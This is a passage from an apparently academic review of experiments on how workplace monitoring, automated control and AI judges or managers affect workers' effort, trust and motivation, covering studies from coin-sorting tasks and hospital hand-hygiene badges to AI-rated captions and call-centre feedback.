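In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder hired 91 students to identify euro coins. Each student took home four boxes containing 780 coins, worth €114.70, and agreed an exact time for returning them the next day. Students could do the job carelessly, return the boxes late or keep some of the coins. Belot and Schröder checked only for carelessness, and only in two of the three groups, where they inspected one of each student's four boxes. Students in one of these groups lost €1 of their €20 fee for more than ten mistakes, and those in the other lost €15 for more than two. The table shows the results.

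| | No check | Check, €1 penalty | Check, €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who kept coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |
| Average working time reported, in minutes | 112 | 113 | 124 |

The harsh penalty reduced mistakes by about a third, but the mild one did not improve accuracy. Both made students more likely to return late. After allowing for differences between the groups, Belot and Schröder estimated that a check raised the chance of returning late by 35 percentage points with the mild penalty and 36 with the harsh one.

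These results let us test multitasking against retaliation. If students were late because they were taking more care over the coins, lateness should have risen mainly under the harsh penalty. But it rose just as much under the mild one, where students made as many mistakes as the unchecked group and reported working just as long. Controlling for working time and mistakes also barely changed the estimates. Lack of time may explain a little of the delay under the harsh penalty, but it can't explain the delay under the mild one.

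Belot and Schröder conclude that the students were punishing an employer who distrusted them, and did so by being late because careless work could cost them money and theft would have troubled their consciences more. The other theories fit less well. If students had inferred from the check that the task was hard, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, or that most people do it badly, as in Sliwka's, they should have made more mistakes. The similar effect of the two penalties also looks like categorical crowding, in which the mere presence of control causes the harm.

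However, students in both checked groups had to make a second trip to collect the part of their fee that depended on the check, while unchecked students received everything at once. The checked students may have resented the inconvenience more than the distrust. The groups were also small, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Given the standard error, the true increase under the mild penalty could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 61 percentage points.

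Theft didn't change, so the students' resentment had limits. The nine who stole mostly took rare coins that collectors would pay more for, such as 50-cent pieces from the Vatican. This is somewhat reassuring for an employer who relies on workers' honesty where stealing would be easy, though nine thieves are too few to rule out a modest effect on theft.

### Does being watched weaken conscience?

Monitored workers might behave worse even if they don't resent their employer. Chase Thiel, who studies business ethics at the University of Wyoming, and his colleagues argue that monitored workers feel less in control of their choices and therefore less responsible for them. In their view, these workers let whoever is watching decide what is acceptable. If they are right, conduct should get worse even in work the employer never intended to monitor, because a worker's sense of responsibility applies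 to the whole job.

*Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) describes a survey and an experiment by the same researchers that support this to different degrees. In the survey of about 100 employees, monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. As in other surveys of monitoring, the misconduct may have led to the monitoring.

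The experiment avoids that objection because the researchers, not the employer, chose whom to watch. They gave tasks to 200 employees in the United States and told some of them they would be monitored electronically. Those employees were more likely to cheat than the others. Mellor doesn't report the size of the difference, so it isn't clear whether an employer should worry about it. The American fundraisers, by contrast, cheated more when checks lapsed, perhaps because the threat of a deduction affected them more than any weakening of conscience.

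Thiel told BRINK News (*Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*) that the effect was weaker in organizations that generally treat people fairly. Workers there were less likely to feel that monitoring had taken away their control, and less likely to misbehave. The fundraisers' opinions of their firm seemed to matter similarly, although neither research team assigned people to good and bad employers.

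### When an employer measures too much

AI makes it cheaper to remedy neglect of unmeasured work by measuring more of it, but an extra measure can make the work worse even when everyone knows the measure shouldn't count. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. Workers chose a category for each image, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time. If the two differed, they could switch their answer.

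A human resources specialist would then score each worker, and the scores would help determine which 30% could return for the same job at double pay. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate each worker was likely to be at the same AI-assisted task.

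Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on the AI was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. When it was visible, they turned down useful advice, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers became no better at choosing when to follow the AI.

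Almog's model explains the loss. Suppose a worker's confidence in her own answer is *q*. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch whenever *q* is below the AI's accuracy of 0.85. If she expects to lose marks for switching, she does so only when

*q* < 0.85 − *λ*,

where *λ* is the penalty she expects, measured in accuracy. With *λ* at 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure of herself keeps her own answer, although the AI is the better bet. The model would also predict a loss if the specialist admired reliance on AI, because workers would then follow it when they knew better.

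To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a quality to emphasize in the public feedback on their Upwork profiles. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when Almog said that the feedback would also reveal how much they had relied on AI. Their fear was reasonable, because other workers did penalize reliance on AI. Some of the workers who returned for a second job rated others, knowing that they would earn more if they were matched with an accurate partner. They marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform didn't help.

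Workers whose reliance was visible had a new reason to look independent, which competed with being accurate. The result is not evidence of crowding out, because the specialist judged both groups and nothing suggests that these workers cared less about the job or the employer. A fall in a measured outcome therefore doesn't prove that supervision has damaged motivation if the supervisor has also begun to measure how people work. A call-scoring system that showed managers how often handlers consulted an AI assistant could have a similar effect, even if the firm wanted them to use it.

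### After monitoring stops

Bénabou and Tirole predicted that the damage from an incentive would be clearest after it ended, and lateness at the Haifa day-care centres did stay high after the fine ended. The best-known workplace evidence comes from hospitals, where staff often fail to clean their hands before seeing a patient. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units where staff wore radio badges that recorded whether they used the soap and sanitizer dispensers. The units introduced the badges at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate their effect from general trends in hygiene.

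According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, hospital staff used hand-hygiene dispensers 28.4 times a day per bed before monitoring began and 46 times when it was launched. Use peaked in the twentieth month and was back to its first-month level after three years. The researchers calculated that, at that rate of decline, the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

Units where more staff had cleaned their hands before monitoring began gained more from it than other units did. This counts against the view that control does the most harm to committed workers. It doesn't refute that view, because a unit's average reveals little about individuals, and because *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015), an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, attributes the larger gains to stronger social norms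 in these units. Staff may accept a monitoring badge more easily when their colleagues already expect clean hands.

Some units later gave up the badges but kept recording how often people used the dispensers. Hand cleaning fell below its original level. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports that people cleaned their hands on about 46% of the required occasions before monitoring and 44% after it ended. UCLA Anderson Review reports a larger drop, from 35 uses a day per bed to 28.4. It also gives 28.4 as the figure for all units before monitoring, so one of the two may be an error.

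Crowding out predicts that hand cleaning will fall below its starting point after monitoring stops. A nurse who used to clean her hands for her patients' sake comes to do it because of the badge, and when the badge is removed she has neither reason. Multitasking would predict only a return to her old habits. In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Dai offered crowding out as the likely explanation but said the data could not show the underlying psychology.

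Another explanation, which RFID Journal mentions, is that staff took the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared about hygiene. RFID Journal also reports that hospitals typically stopped monitoring when the budget ran out. A hospital short of money may have cut staff or training too, and busier nurses clean their hands less. Monitoring ended in only nine units according to the conference abstract, or 12 according to RFID Journal, and these were not chosen at random. A drop of two percentage points in so few units is weak evidence of lasting damage, though it is good evidence that years of monitoring had not created a habit.

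Other hospitals had different results. The review *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems* describes a trial by Storey and colleagues in which staff wore badges that turned from green to amber to red when they missed an occasion to clean their hands. Compliance tripled to 66.5% and stayed up in the next phase, when the badges no longer changed colour. However, the system was still monitoring staff in that phase, and only the colour reminders had stopped.

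*The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit where an infection-control nurse openly watched staff and, in some sessions, told them straight afterwards how they had done. Compliance was about 64% while she was there, with or without her comments. Hidden closed-circuit cameras recorded 41.5% beforehand and 42% afterwards, so the overall rate showed no sign of lasting harm. However, staff now cleaned their hands more often before sterile procedures, which the nurse had emphasized, and after contact with body fluids. They did so less often before touching a patient and after touching things around the bed.

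## Does control signal distrust when an algorithm chooses it?

The students who returned their coins late could resent Belot and Schröder for deciding to check their work. Several theories of crowding out depend on what a worker thinks her employer meant by such a decision. An algorithm has no intentions of this kind, so its control should insult people less than a person's control does. People should also feel less grateful when an algorithm chooses not to control them.

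Suppose a worker gives *b* units of effort when nobody's opinion of her is involved. She adds *g* out of gratitude if a person chooses to trust her, and withholds *h* out of resentment if a person chooses to control her. Control also adds *d* through discipline. If an algorithm's choice causes neither gratitude nor resentment, her effort is as follows:

| Who chooses | Worker left free | Worker controlled |
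|---|---|---|
| A person | *b* + *g* | *b* + *d* − *h* |
| An algorithm | *b* | *b* + *d* |

Control should then raise effort more when an algorithm chooses it, by *d* instead of *d* − *g* − *h*. An employer who lets the algorithm choose avoids *h* but loses *g*.

In the experiment by Burdin and colleagues, the neutral student lowered only what free agents gave, which is evidence for *g* but not for *h*. They advise employers to keep the power to control but not use it, rather than give it to an outsider. They add that the student was not acting on the principal's behalf, which makes the student a poor stand-in for software an employer has bought.

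Some evidence suggests that the same loss of gratitude may occur with machines. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, and can respond to a partner's actions without feeling obliged to return a favour. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) describes an experiment by Corgnet in which a person or an algorithm dismissed one of two workers. Workers reacted worse to dismissal by a person. Those who kept their jobs generally performed better if a person had picked them, though the difference was not significant for most tasks.

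### When an algorithm imposes the minimum

*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) provides the most direct test. It analyzes 244 pairs of principals and agents, nearly all of them students, who took part online. In each round, the agent had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints. Every correct slider earned the agent and the principal 12 points, or 6 cents, each.

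Before each of five rounds, the agent learned whether she had to reach a minimum, which was 4, 13 or 26 sliders depending on the pair. If she fell short, she earned nothing for that round, though the principal still received 12 points per slider. The principal decided whether to impose the minimum in 115 pairs, and an algorithm decided on the principal's behalf in the other 129. The algorithm chose at random, but participants knew only that an algorithm would decide. Principals imposed the minimum 44.5% of the time and the algorithm 50.1%, so agents in the two groups faced control about equally often.

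The researchers had planned to look first at the opening round, where neither control nor its source had any detectable effect. Over all five rounds, control by a person raised output by 2.4 sliders, on an average of about 28. Control by the algorithm raised it by 0.2, which could easily be chance. The difference between these effects was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.058) and was in the opposite direction from what the missing-intention argument predicts. The table gives the estimates for each group, in sliders relative to agents whom a person had left free.

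| Who chose | Agent left free | Agent controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 0 | +2.4 |
| The algorithm | +2.1 | +2.3 |

Controlled agents performed similarly regardless of who or what had chosen to control them. Agents whom a principal had trusted placed the fewest sliders, although gratitude should have led them to place more.

This result is too fragile to overturn the findings on gratitude. In the practice round, before anyone faced a minimum, the algorithm group placed 1.7 more sliders on average than the other group. After subtracting this difference, free agents look much the same in both groups, and the agents controlled by a person stand out. Principals also chose when to impose the minimum, whereas the algorithm imposed it at random, so the agents a principal controlled may have differed from those a principal left free. Finally, each slider earned the agent as much as it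 earned her principal. She had her own reason to place as many as she could, so she had little purely voluntary effort to give in thanks or withhold in protest.

Agents' answers to questions fit the missing-intention argument much better. On a scale from 1 to 5, agents in the principal's group rated their motivation at 3.39 with control and 4.01 without it. In the algorithm group, the ratings were 3.81 and 3.83. Agents also rated control by a person as less benevolent than control by the algorithm (51 against 58 out of 100). The gap was widest for the trivial minimum of 4, at 55 for a person and 71 for the algorithm. With the minimum of 26, which was more than the average agent had managed in practice, the person was rated higher, at 50 against 38. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling do not report that reversal as significant, but it raises the possibility that people excuse an algorithm only while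 its demands are mild. As with Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, agents reported a loss of motivation that did not show in their work.

After the last round, each agent received 100 points and could send any number of them to the same principal. The experimenter tripled whatever the agent sent, and the principal decided how much to return, so the amount sent measured trust. Agents who had faced control were less likely to send anything, but among all agents, control made no significant difference to the amount sent.

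According to the paper's abstract, this loss of trust is due to control by a human principal, but the detailed results don't support that emphasis. Agents were about equally likely to trust the principal whether a person or the algorithm had chosen control (*p* > 0.70), and the researchers conclude that control reduces trust whatever its source. In an exploratory analysis, men's trust fell much less after control by the algorithm than after control by a person, but only 79 of the agents were men.

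If the general result holds, it counts against the argument from missing intention, because some agents apparently trusted principals in the algorithm group less even though those principals had no say in whether their agents faced a minimum. But the evidence is thin, since only 23 of the 240 agents in this analysis sent nothing.

### A bonus threshold fixed in advance

A manager can look at someone's work before deciding whether it deserves a bonus, but software needs its criteria in advance. Strobel tested whether setting the criteria in advance affects effort. He added a bonus to Falk and Kosfeld's game, with 254 workers on Mechanical Turk as agents and managers as principals. The experimenter paid another 120 points to each worker whose transfer reached a threshold.

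The manager set the threshold before seeing the transfer in the version Strobel calls automated, and after seeing it in the other version. Either the manager or a random draw determined which version applied, and every worker stated what she would give in each. Workers later said what threshold they had expected.

| | Manager picked the version | Random draw picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, threshold set afterwards | 63.4 | 60.0 |
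| Transfer, threshold set in advance | 50.4 | 51.5 |
| Expected threshold, set afterwards | 57.3 | 55.8 |
| Expected threshold, set in advance | 45.7 | 46.0 |

Workers gave about 11 points less under a threshold set in advance (the rigid version) than under the flexible version. Transfers did not differ significantly by who had chosen the version. They should have been lower still when the manager chose the rigid one if workers resented a manager for choosing not to look at their work, as Strobel had thought they might. Similar shares of workers called the two versions fair, about 81% for the rigid one and 84% for the flexible one.

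Workers did expect a lower threshold, by about as much as they lowered their transfers. They were wrong, because managers set similar thresholds in both versions. Strobel suggests that workers hoped managers would set a lower threshold to compensate for the rule's inflexibility. Since workers stated their expectations after choosing and earned nothing for accuracy, some may have been justifying the choices they had already made.

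A person set the threshold in both versions, so the experiment can't show how workers react to a threshold chosen by a machine. It does show that an automated rule can reduce effort even if nobody feels insulted. Herz and Zihlmann's photo workers may have been protesting, but the workers in this experiment seem mostly to have misjudged what they needed to do. An employer could presumably correct that by announcing the threshold.

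### Low ratings from an AI manager

An unfavourable judgement ought to hurt more than a required minimum of four sliders. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) simulated a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 players tried to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. Players first rated themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced. After each round, a manager rated them on the same scale, and that rating determined whether they received a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents.

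One group of workers had a skilled human player as manager, another had an AI that followed rules about how quickly a player should progress towards the pickaxe, and a third had an AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos. A fourth group had a human manager who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before rating anyone, but these workers knew only that their manager was a human player. The last row of the table shows what workers would have received if their own descriptions had determined the bonus.

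| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers' own description | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than human managers. Workers still thought its evaluations were just as fair on average, and their reported motivation did not fall significantly. Under a human manager, workers felt much less fairly treated when a rating fell below their own description than when it matched. That gap was less than half as large under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm's rating as objective and unintended, so they don't take a low one as disrespect.

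The results from the group with an AI-advised human manager support this explanation. These workers' ratings partly reflected the same AI's judgement, but they believed that a person had judged them, and their sense of fairness again depended on whether the rating matched their own view. The researchers did not find that this group's reactions were significantly muted, but this does not show that the reactions were as strong as under an unadvised human.

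The other AI's effects are harder to explain. It paid 60% less than human managers, workers considered it less fair, and their motivation fell. Their reactions to low ratings were not significantly weaker than those of workers under a human manager. Yet this AI had no more intentions than the rule-based one, and workers under both saw the same robot figure with the same label. Dong and colleagues say the size of the pay cuts, the way the AI judged, or both could be responsible. People may accept an impersonal judgment only if it seems roughly right, and this AI rated almost half of its workers as beginners when only 8% had described themselves that way.

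The rule-based AI saved money differently, by almost never giving the top rating. It was not clearly more likely than human managers to rate people below their own descriptions. Most workers received the middle rating, as most had expected, and could not know that human managers gave the top rating 46% of the time. So workers may have seemed to tolerate low pay partly because they didn't know what others earned, but that can't explain why low ratings themselves caused less offence.

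The stakes were also lower than "40% less" suggests. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, so the rule-based AI reduced total pay by only about 4%. The study measured motivation through workers' answers to four questions about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, and the published results don't compare how quickly or how well people made pickaxes. Motivation fell by an estimated 0.07 under the rule-based AI and 0.14 under the harsher one, but these estimates are close enough that the true effects may have been the same.

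### The person behind the machine

In other experiments, people have reacted more strongly to unfairness from an AI than from a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites two studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants rejected unfair offers more readily when they came from an AI. The paper's own experiments asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States what most others would consider appropriate. Respondents judged a language model's offers less appropriate than the same offers from a person, and thought it more appropriate to reject them. They did not particularly object to a model rejecting offers on somebody's behalf.

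The difference from Minecraft may come from who profits. In these experiments the language model acted for a person who would keep whatever it didn't give away, and Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people may see a low offer as an attempt to exploit them, using the machine to deflect the blame. The human managers in Minecraft received a fixed 50 cents a round however they rated people, and nobody profited from a low rating. Employers profit when software awards smaller bonuses, so workers have more reason to suspect a profit motive than the Minecraft players did.

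*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) reports that many app-based workers in India thought the app merely carried out decisions made by people. When researchers asked who decided how the app distributed orders, pay and incentives, workers named supervisors, team leaders, store managers and a central team. Workers who believe this could still read distrust into automated control.

People may also take offence at a machine's authority even if they don't suspect that a person is behind it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment that found no significant difference in workers' performance, motivation or sense of fairness under AI and human managers. It also describes five studies, some using a manager built on the language model GPT-3, in which people under algorithmic management felt lower in status and reported more negative emotions.

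Some of the apparent advantage of algorithms may come from treating everyone alike, which doesn't require software. In *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*, the impersonal rules that reduced the hidden costs applied to all agents in advance, whereas the personal restrictions singled out one agent. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's algorithm imposed the minimum on some agents and not others, so it may have lacked this advantage.

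### Spared costs or a lost safeguard?

Where workers do react less strongly to an algorithm, an unwelcome decision does the employer less hidden harm. Workers can benefit too, because resenting an accurate rating helps nobody, and a worker who suspects her manager of favouritism may prefer software. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment with 50 warehouse workers who collected goods from shelves. Half got their item lists from a manager and half by scanning a bar code, which appeared to remove the manager from the decision. Those who scanned the code were more productive.

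Dong and colleagues draw a much darker conclusion from their results and call it "silent exploitation". When a manager underrates workers, some will normally complain, work less hard or leave, which gives the manager a reason to reconsider. If workers accept the same treatment from software, the employer can keep underpaying them without resistance. Dong and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whether an AI system suppresses such reactions, as well as whether it is accurate and efficient.

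Whether the Minecraft workers were exploited depends on whether they deserved higher ratings, and the experiment couldn't show this because it had no independent measure of skill. The human managers lost nothing by being generous, so they may have been too kind. The safeguard still matters, because the software will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a scoring system marks a call handler's kindest calls as cold because she speaks quietly. If a manager gave her those marks, she would probably argue, and the manager might listen to the calls again. If she accepts the marks from software without complaint, neither the error nor the deduction from her pay is corrected. Her silence is also weak evidence that she still feels goodwill, since agents in the slider experiment kept working as hard under the algorithm's control even though control made agents less likely to trust their principal.

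The silence may not last once workers can compare their treatment. The Minecraft players could not talk to one another. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* documents delivery workers in Delhi logging out of their app and no longer accepting orders. They said they did this because their pay had fallen while new recruits earned more for the same work.

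## Do people work less well when an AI judges them?

Workers who accept a low mark from software without protest may still put less into their next piece of work. The Minecraft experiment measured how players felt about their ratings, and the slider experiment used a task that a computer can score perfectly. Most office work is harder to judge, and people may write differently for a reader that isn't human. Several newer experiments therefore keep the task and rewards the same, change only who or what judges the work, and examine the work people produce.

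### Captions for a person or a chatbot

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, hired 208 Americans online to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a street vendor squeezing oranges. Captions had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and a judge scored them on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. About half the writers knew their judge was a graduate student, and the rest knew it was ChatGPT. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture.

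Both kinds of judge then graded every caption, whichever one the writer had been expecting.

| | Writer expected a person | Writer expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Average time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

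When ChatGPT judged their captions, people produced more text in less time. They also pasted text about twice as often, which suggests that more of them used outside tools, including ChatGPT. The time saved came from this pasting, because writers who typed their own captions took about as long for either judge.

The apparent difference in quality between the two sets of grades disappears once length is taken into account. At any given length, captions written for ChatGPT scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower, whether people or ChatGPT graded them. The students gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters should have raised their grades by 0.22 points, but the actual rise was 0.10.

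This adjustment has a weakness. Writers chose how long to make their captions, partly in response to the judge, so two captions of equal length may come from different kinds of writer. Without the adjustment, ChatGPT's grades still show a drop in quality, but the students' grades show a slight gain, which came from the pasted text. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an AI judge changes how people write than that it makes their writing worse.

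ChatGPT graded everything for $11.67, plus a day's work on the program that ran it. The three students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total, so even one student would have cost about 185 times the $11.67. An employer might well accept slightly worse captions to save that much, but a law firm might not accept slightly worse advice on probate.

### Volunteers for a food bank

The caption writers were working for money. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, tested people who also had a charitable reason to work. They asked 2,280 Americans to spend a few minutes helping an unnamed good cause, and 1,491 agreed. The volunteers watched a short video about hunger and wrote a message encouraging people to give to a local food bank.

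Some volunteers expected a group of people to judge how effective their message was, and others expected an AI to judge it. Some volunteers in each condition also earned a cent for every point of their rating, up to a dollar, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best. Nobody set a target time, so Abel and colleagues used the time spent writing as a measure of effort.

Unpaid volunteers with human judges wrote for 294 seconds on average. Performance pay added about 42 seconds when the judges were human and about 26 when the judge was an AI. Across all volunteers, those judged by an AI wrote for 23 seconds less than those judged by humans when they were paid, and 7 seconds less when they were not, but either difference could be due to chance.

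The effect was much clearer among volunteers who cared less about the cause. Before the task, all volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how much the government should prioritize food shortages over other social problems. Abel and colleagues split them at the median rating of 80. The table shows how much the AI judge changed writing time, in seconds, in each half.

| | Less committed | More committed |
|---|---|---|
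| No performance pay | −36 | +22 |
| Performance pay | −40 | −10 |

Less committed volunteers spent 12% to 14% less time writing when an AI judged them. The differences among more committed volunteers were not statistically significant. Performance pay did not close the gap between AI and human judging. Less committed volunteers with an AI judge and performance pay wrote for about as long as those with human judges and no pay, so a charity that introduced AI judging and performance pay together would be paying bonuses for roughly the same effort as before.

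The effect on quality is less certain. Among unpaid, less committed volunteers, being judged by an AI lowered the ratings other people gave their messages by about 3.5 points out of 100. Ratings did not drop among those who were paid, although their writing time fell just as much. By the study's estimate, writing for 36 fewer seconds should lower a rating by only about half a point, so either the unpaid volunteers also concentrated less or part of the drop was due to chance. These volunteers also spent 16% less time on the optional task of writing hashtags for the campaign.

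### Weaker motives or a doubtful judge?

Lower effort under an AI judge does not prove that the AI has weakened anybody's motivation. A worker who doubts the judge's accuracy has less to gain by doing good work, however much she cares about it. With her own motivation included, the earlier condition for careful work becomes

*v* + (*p* − *f*) × *L* ≥ *c*,

where *p* is now her own estimate of the chance that the judge marks down careless work, and *f* her estimate of the chance that it wrongly marks down careful work.

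Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking care over a call costs a handler £1 of effort, that she values a good call at 60p for its own sake (*v*), and that a bad mark costs her £1. She thinks her manager catches 70% of careless calls and wrongly fails 10% of careful ones. Taking care is then worth £1.20 to her, 60p for its own sake and 60p for the lower risk of a bad mark, so she does it. She thinks the software catches 50% and wrongly fails 30%. The lower risk is then worth only 20p, which brings the total to 80p, so she stops taking care even though *v* is still 60p.

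The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Evidence that the software marks accurately should bring the handler's effort back if she only doubts its accuracy, but it won't help much if being scored by a machine has reduced *v*.

The caption experiment can't separate the two. Its bonus went to a fixed share of captions, so expecting ChatGPT to be lenient gave writers no reason to relax. But they would have had less reason to try if they expected it to rank captions badly. If the ranking were random, every caption would have a 30% chance of the dollar, however good it was. Some writers may also have tried to guess what each judge would reward. Almog and colleagues suggest that people expected human graders to prefer concise captions. If so, they guessed wrong, because the student graders rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did.

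Abel and colleagues measured these doubts. Unpaid volunteers rated the AI about 1.1 points out of 10 lower than human judges on its ability to identify the most effective messages. They also rated it less fair and less transparent, by smaller margins. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate factor, here the volunteers' opinion of the judge.

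In the researchers' model for this test, the AI judge reduced unpaid, less committed volunteers' writing time by 41 seconds. Each extra point that volunteers gave the judge for ability went with about 10 more seconds of writing. Among volunteers who rated their judges equally able, the reduction was 31 seconds, so doubts about ability account for about a quarter of the effect. Adding fairness and transparency to the model explained almost nothing more.

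That quarter is a rough estimate. Opinions of the judge were not randomly assigned, and volunteers who enjoyed the task may have both thought well of the judge and written for longer, which would make doubts about the judge look more important than they are. But a single question measures an opinion imprecisely, which would have the opposite effect.

The AI judge reduced effort almost as much among people who could not earn a bonus as among those who could. If people were holding back because an unreliable judge made the bonus less dependent on good work, effort should have fallen mainly among those who could earn one. The others had no money at stake, though they could still have wanted the judge to recognize a good message.

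Much of the remaining loss probably comes from something other than doubts about accuracy, possibly a loss of esteem, which Ellingsen and Johannesson's theory treats as a reason to work. When the caption writers rated how happy a high score would make them, apart from the money, the average was 4.41 out of 5 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. Workers have less reason to do well if they lose an appreciative reader, as they do if they resent being controlled. But resentment of control can't explain the gap between the judges, because both groups in both experiments knew that their work would be judged.

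### Who works less hard?

Herz and Zihlmann found that a limit on rejected photographs reduced the output of their most motivated workers and hardly affected the rest. Abel and colleagues found a loss only among less committed volunteers. These findings conflict, so an employer can't tell from them whether AI supervision will demoralize her best workers.

Herz and Zihlmann compared workers who faced a check with workers who faced none, so their result includes any offence workers took at being checked. Abel and colleagues compared judgment by people with judgment by AI. If being judged at all had discouraged the most committed volunteers, it would have done so equally under both, and the experiment would not have detected it.

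The condition for careful work shows how both results could be true. Take the handler who values a good call at 60p and a colleague who values it at £1.10, when effort costs each of them £1. Replacing the manager with software they both distrust changes only the first handler's behaviour, because the colleague would take care even if nobody judged her calls. Suppose instead that nobody has been judging calls, and the firm introduces a crude quota that catches almost no one but offends all the handlers, cutting each one's *v* by 30%. The colleague's falls to 77p, so she stops taking care, while the first handler was already careless and doesn't change.

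Committed volunteers provide one piece of evidence for this account. They doubted the AI's ability about as much as the others did but kept writing, apparently because they didn't need a competent judge.

Motivation also meant different things in the two experiments. Abel and colleagues note that they measured commitment to a cause, not enjoyment of the writing. Someone who wants hungry people to be fed still has that reason to work when a machine judges the result. Enjoyment is easier to lose if Deci and Ryan are right that control spoils interesting activities. Herz and Zihlmann's measures were closer to interest and diligence, but for the purest measure of interest, being a lacrosse player or fan, the difference could easily be due to chance. The distinction between interest and commitment is therefore a plausible explanation, but it has little direct support.

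The food bank result is less firm than it looks. The measure of commitment has some validity, since volunteers in the more committed half gave 27% more of their bonus to the food bank. But with human judges and no pay, they wrote for no longer than the less committed half. Even a volunteer classed as "less committed" might have scored the cause at 75 out of 100.

The difference in the AI's effect between the less and more committed halves of the volunteers is also clear only without pay. Abel and colleagues report that it is significant with pay too, but they rely on a coefficient that compares paid volunteers judged by AI with unpaid volunteers judged by people. Among paid volunteers, the AI's effect was about 30 seconds worse for the less committed half than for the more committed half, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

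*The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* reports a field experiment on sales staff with a result closer to Herz and Zihlmann's. An AI supervisor that collected data on staff and gave them feedback made the lowest-ranked sellers more productive and the highest-ranked less productive. But rank reflects skill as well as motivation. The weakest sellers had the most to learn from the feedback, and the best may have lost time following suggestions they didn't need.

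### Good advice with an unpopular label

A supervisor's judgement can also teach people to do better. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied this at an Asian financial company whose call-centre staff telephoned people with overdue loans. For a month, 265 recent recruits received a daily email that highlighted mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. Either an AI or an experienced manager examined five calls and wrote the feedback. The company separately chose at random whether to label it as coming from the AI or from a manager, so about half the recruits were told the wrong source.

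The table shows the average amount each group collected per day, in local currency.

| Who wrote the feedback | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Feedback from the AI raised collections by 12.9% on average, and the AI label lowered them by 5.4%. An employer who openly replaced managers with this system would still collect 6.9% more (moving from the bottom right of the table to the top left), so the label offset a good part of the benefit but not all of it.

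The AI identified about 24 mistakes per email, compared with the managers' 11, and offered more corrections for each mistake. In a pilot, it was wrong about fewer than 1% of the mistakes it identified. Staff still trusted feedback less when it was labelled as AI feedback, and they learned less from it. Among recruits whose feedback came from the AI, those who knew this had eliminated 14 of their early mistakes by the fourth week, while those who believed a manager had written it had eliminated 18.

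This looks more like distrust of the AI than lost motivation. Recruits who distrust advice have a reason to ignore it, even if they are as motivated as before. Their distrust was mistaken, so the company could in principle have corrected it by showing them the AI's record. But the label also made recruits much more afraid that AI would replace them, and evidence of the AI's skill might have increased that fear.

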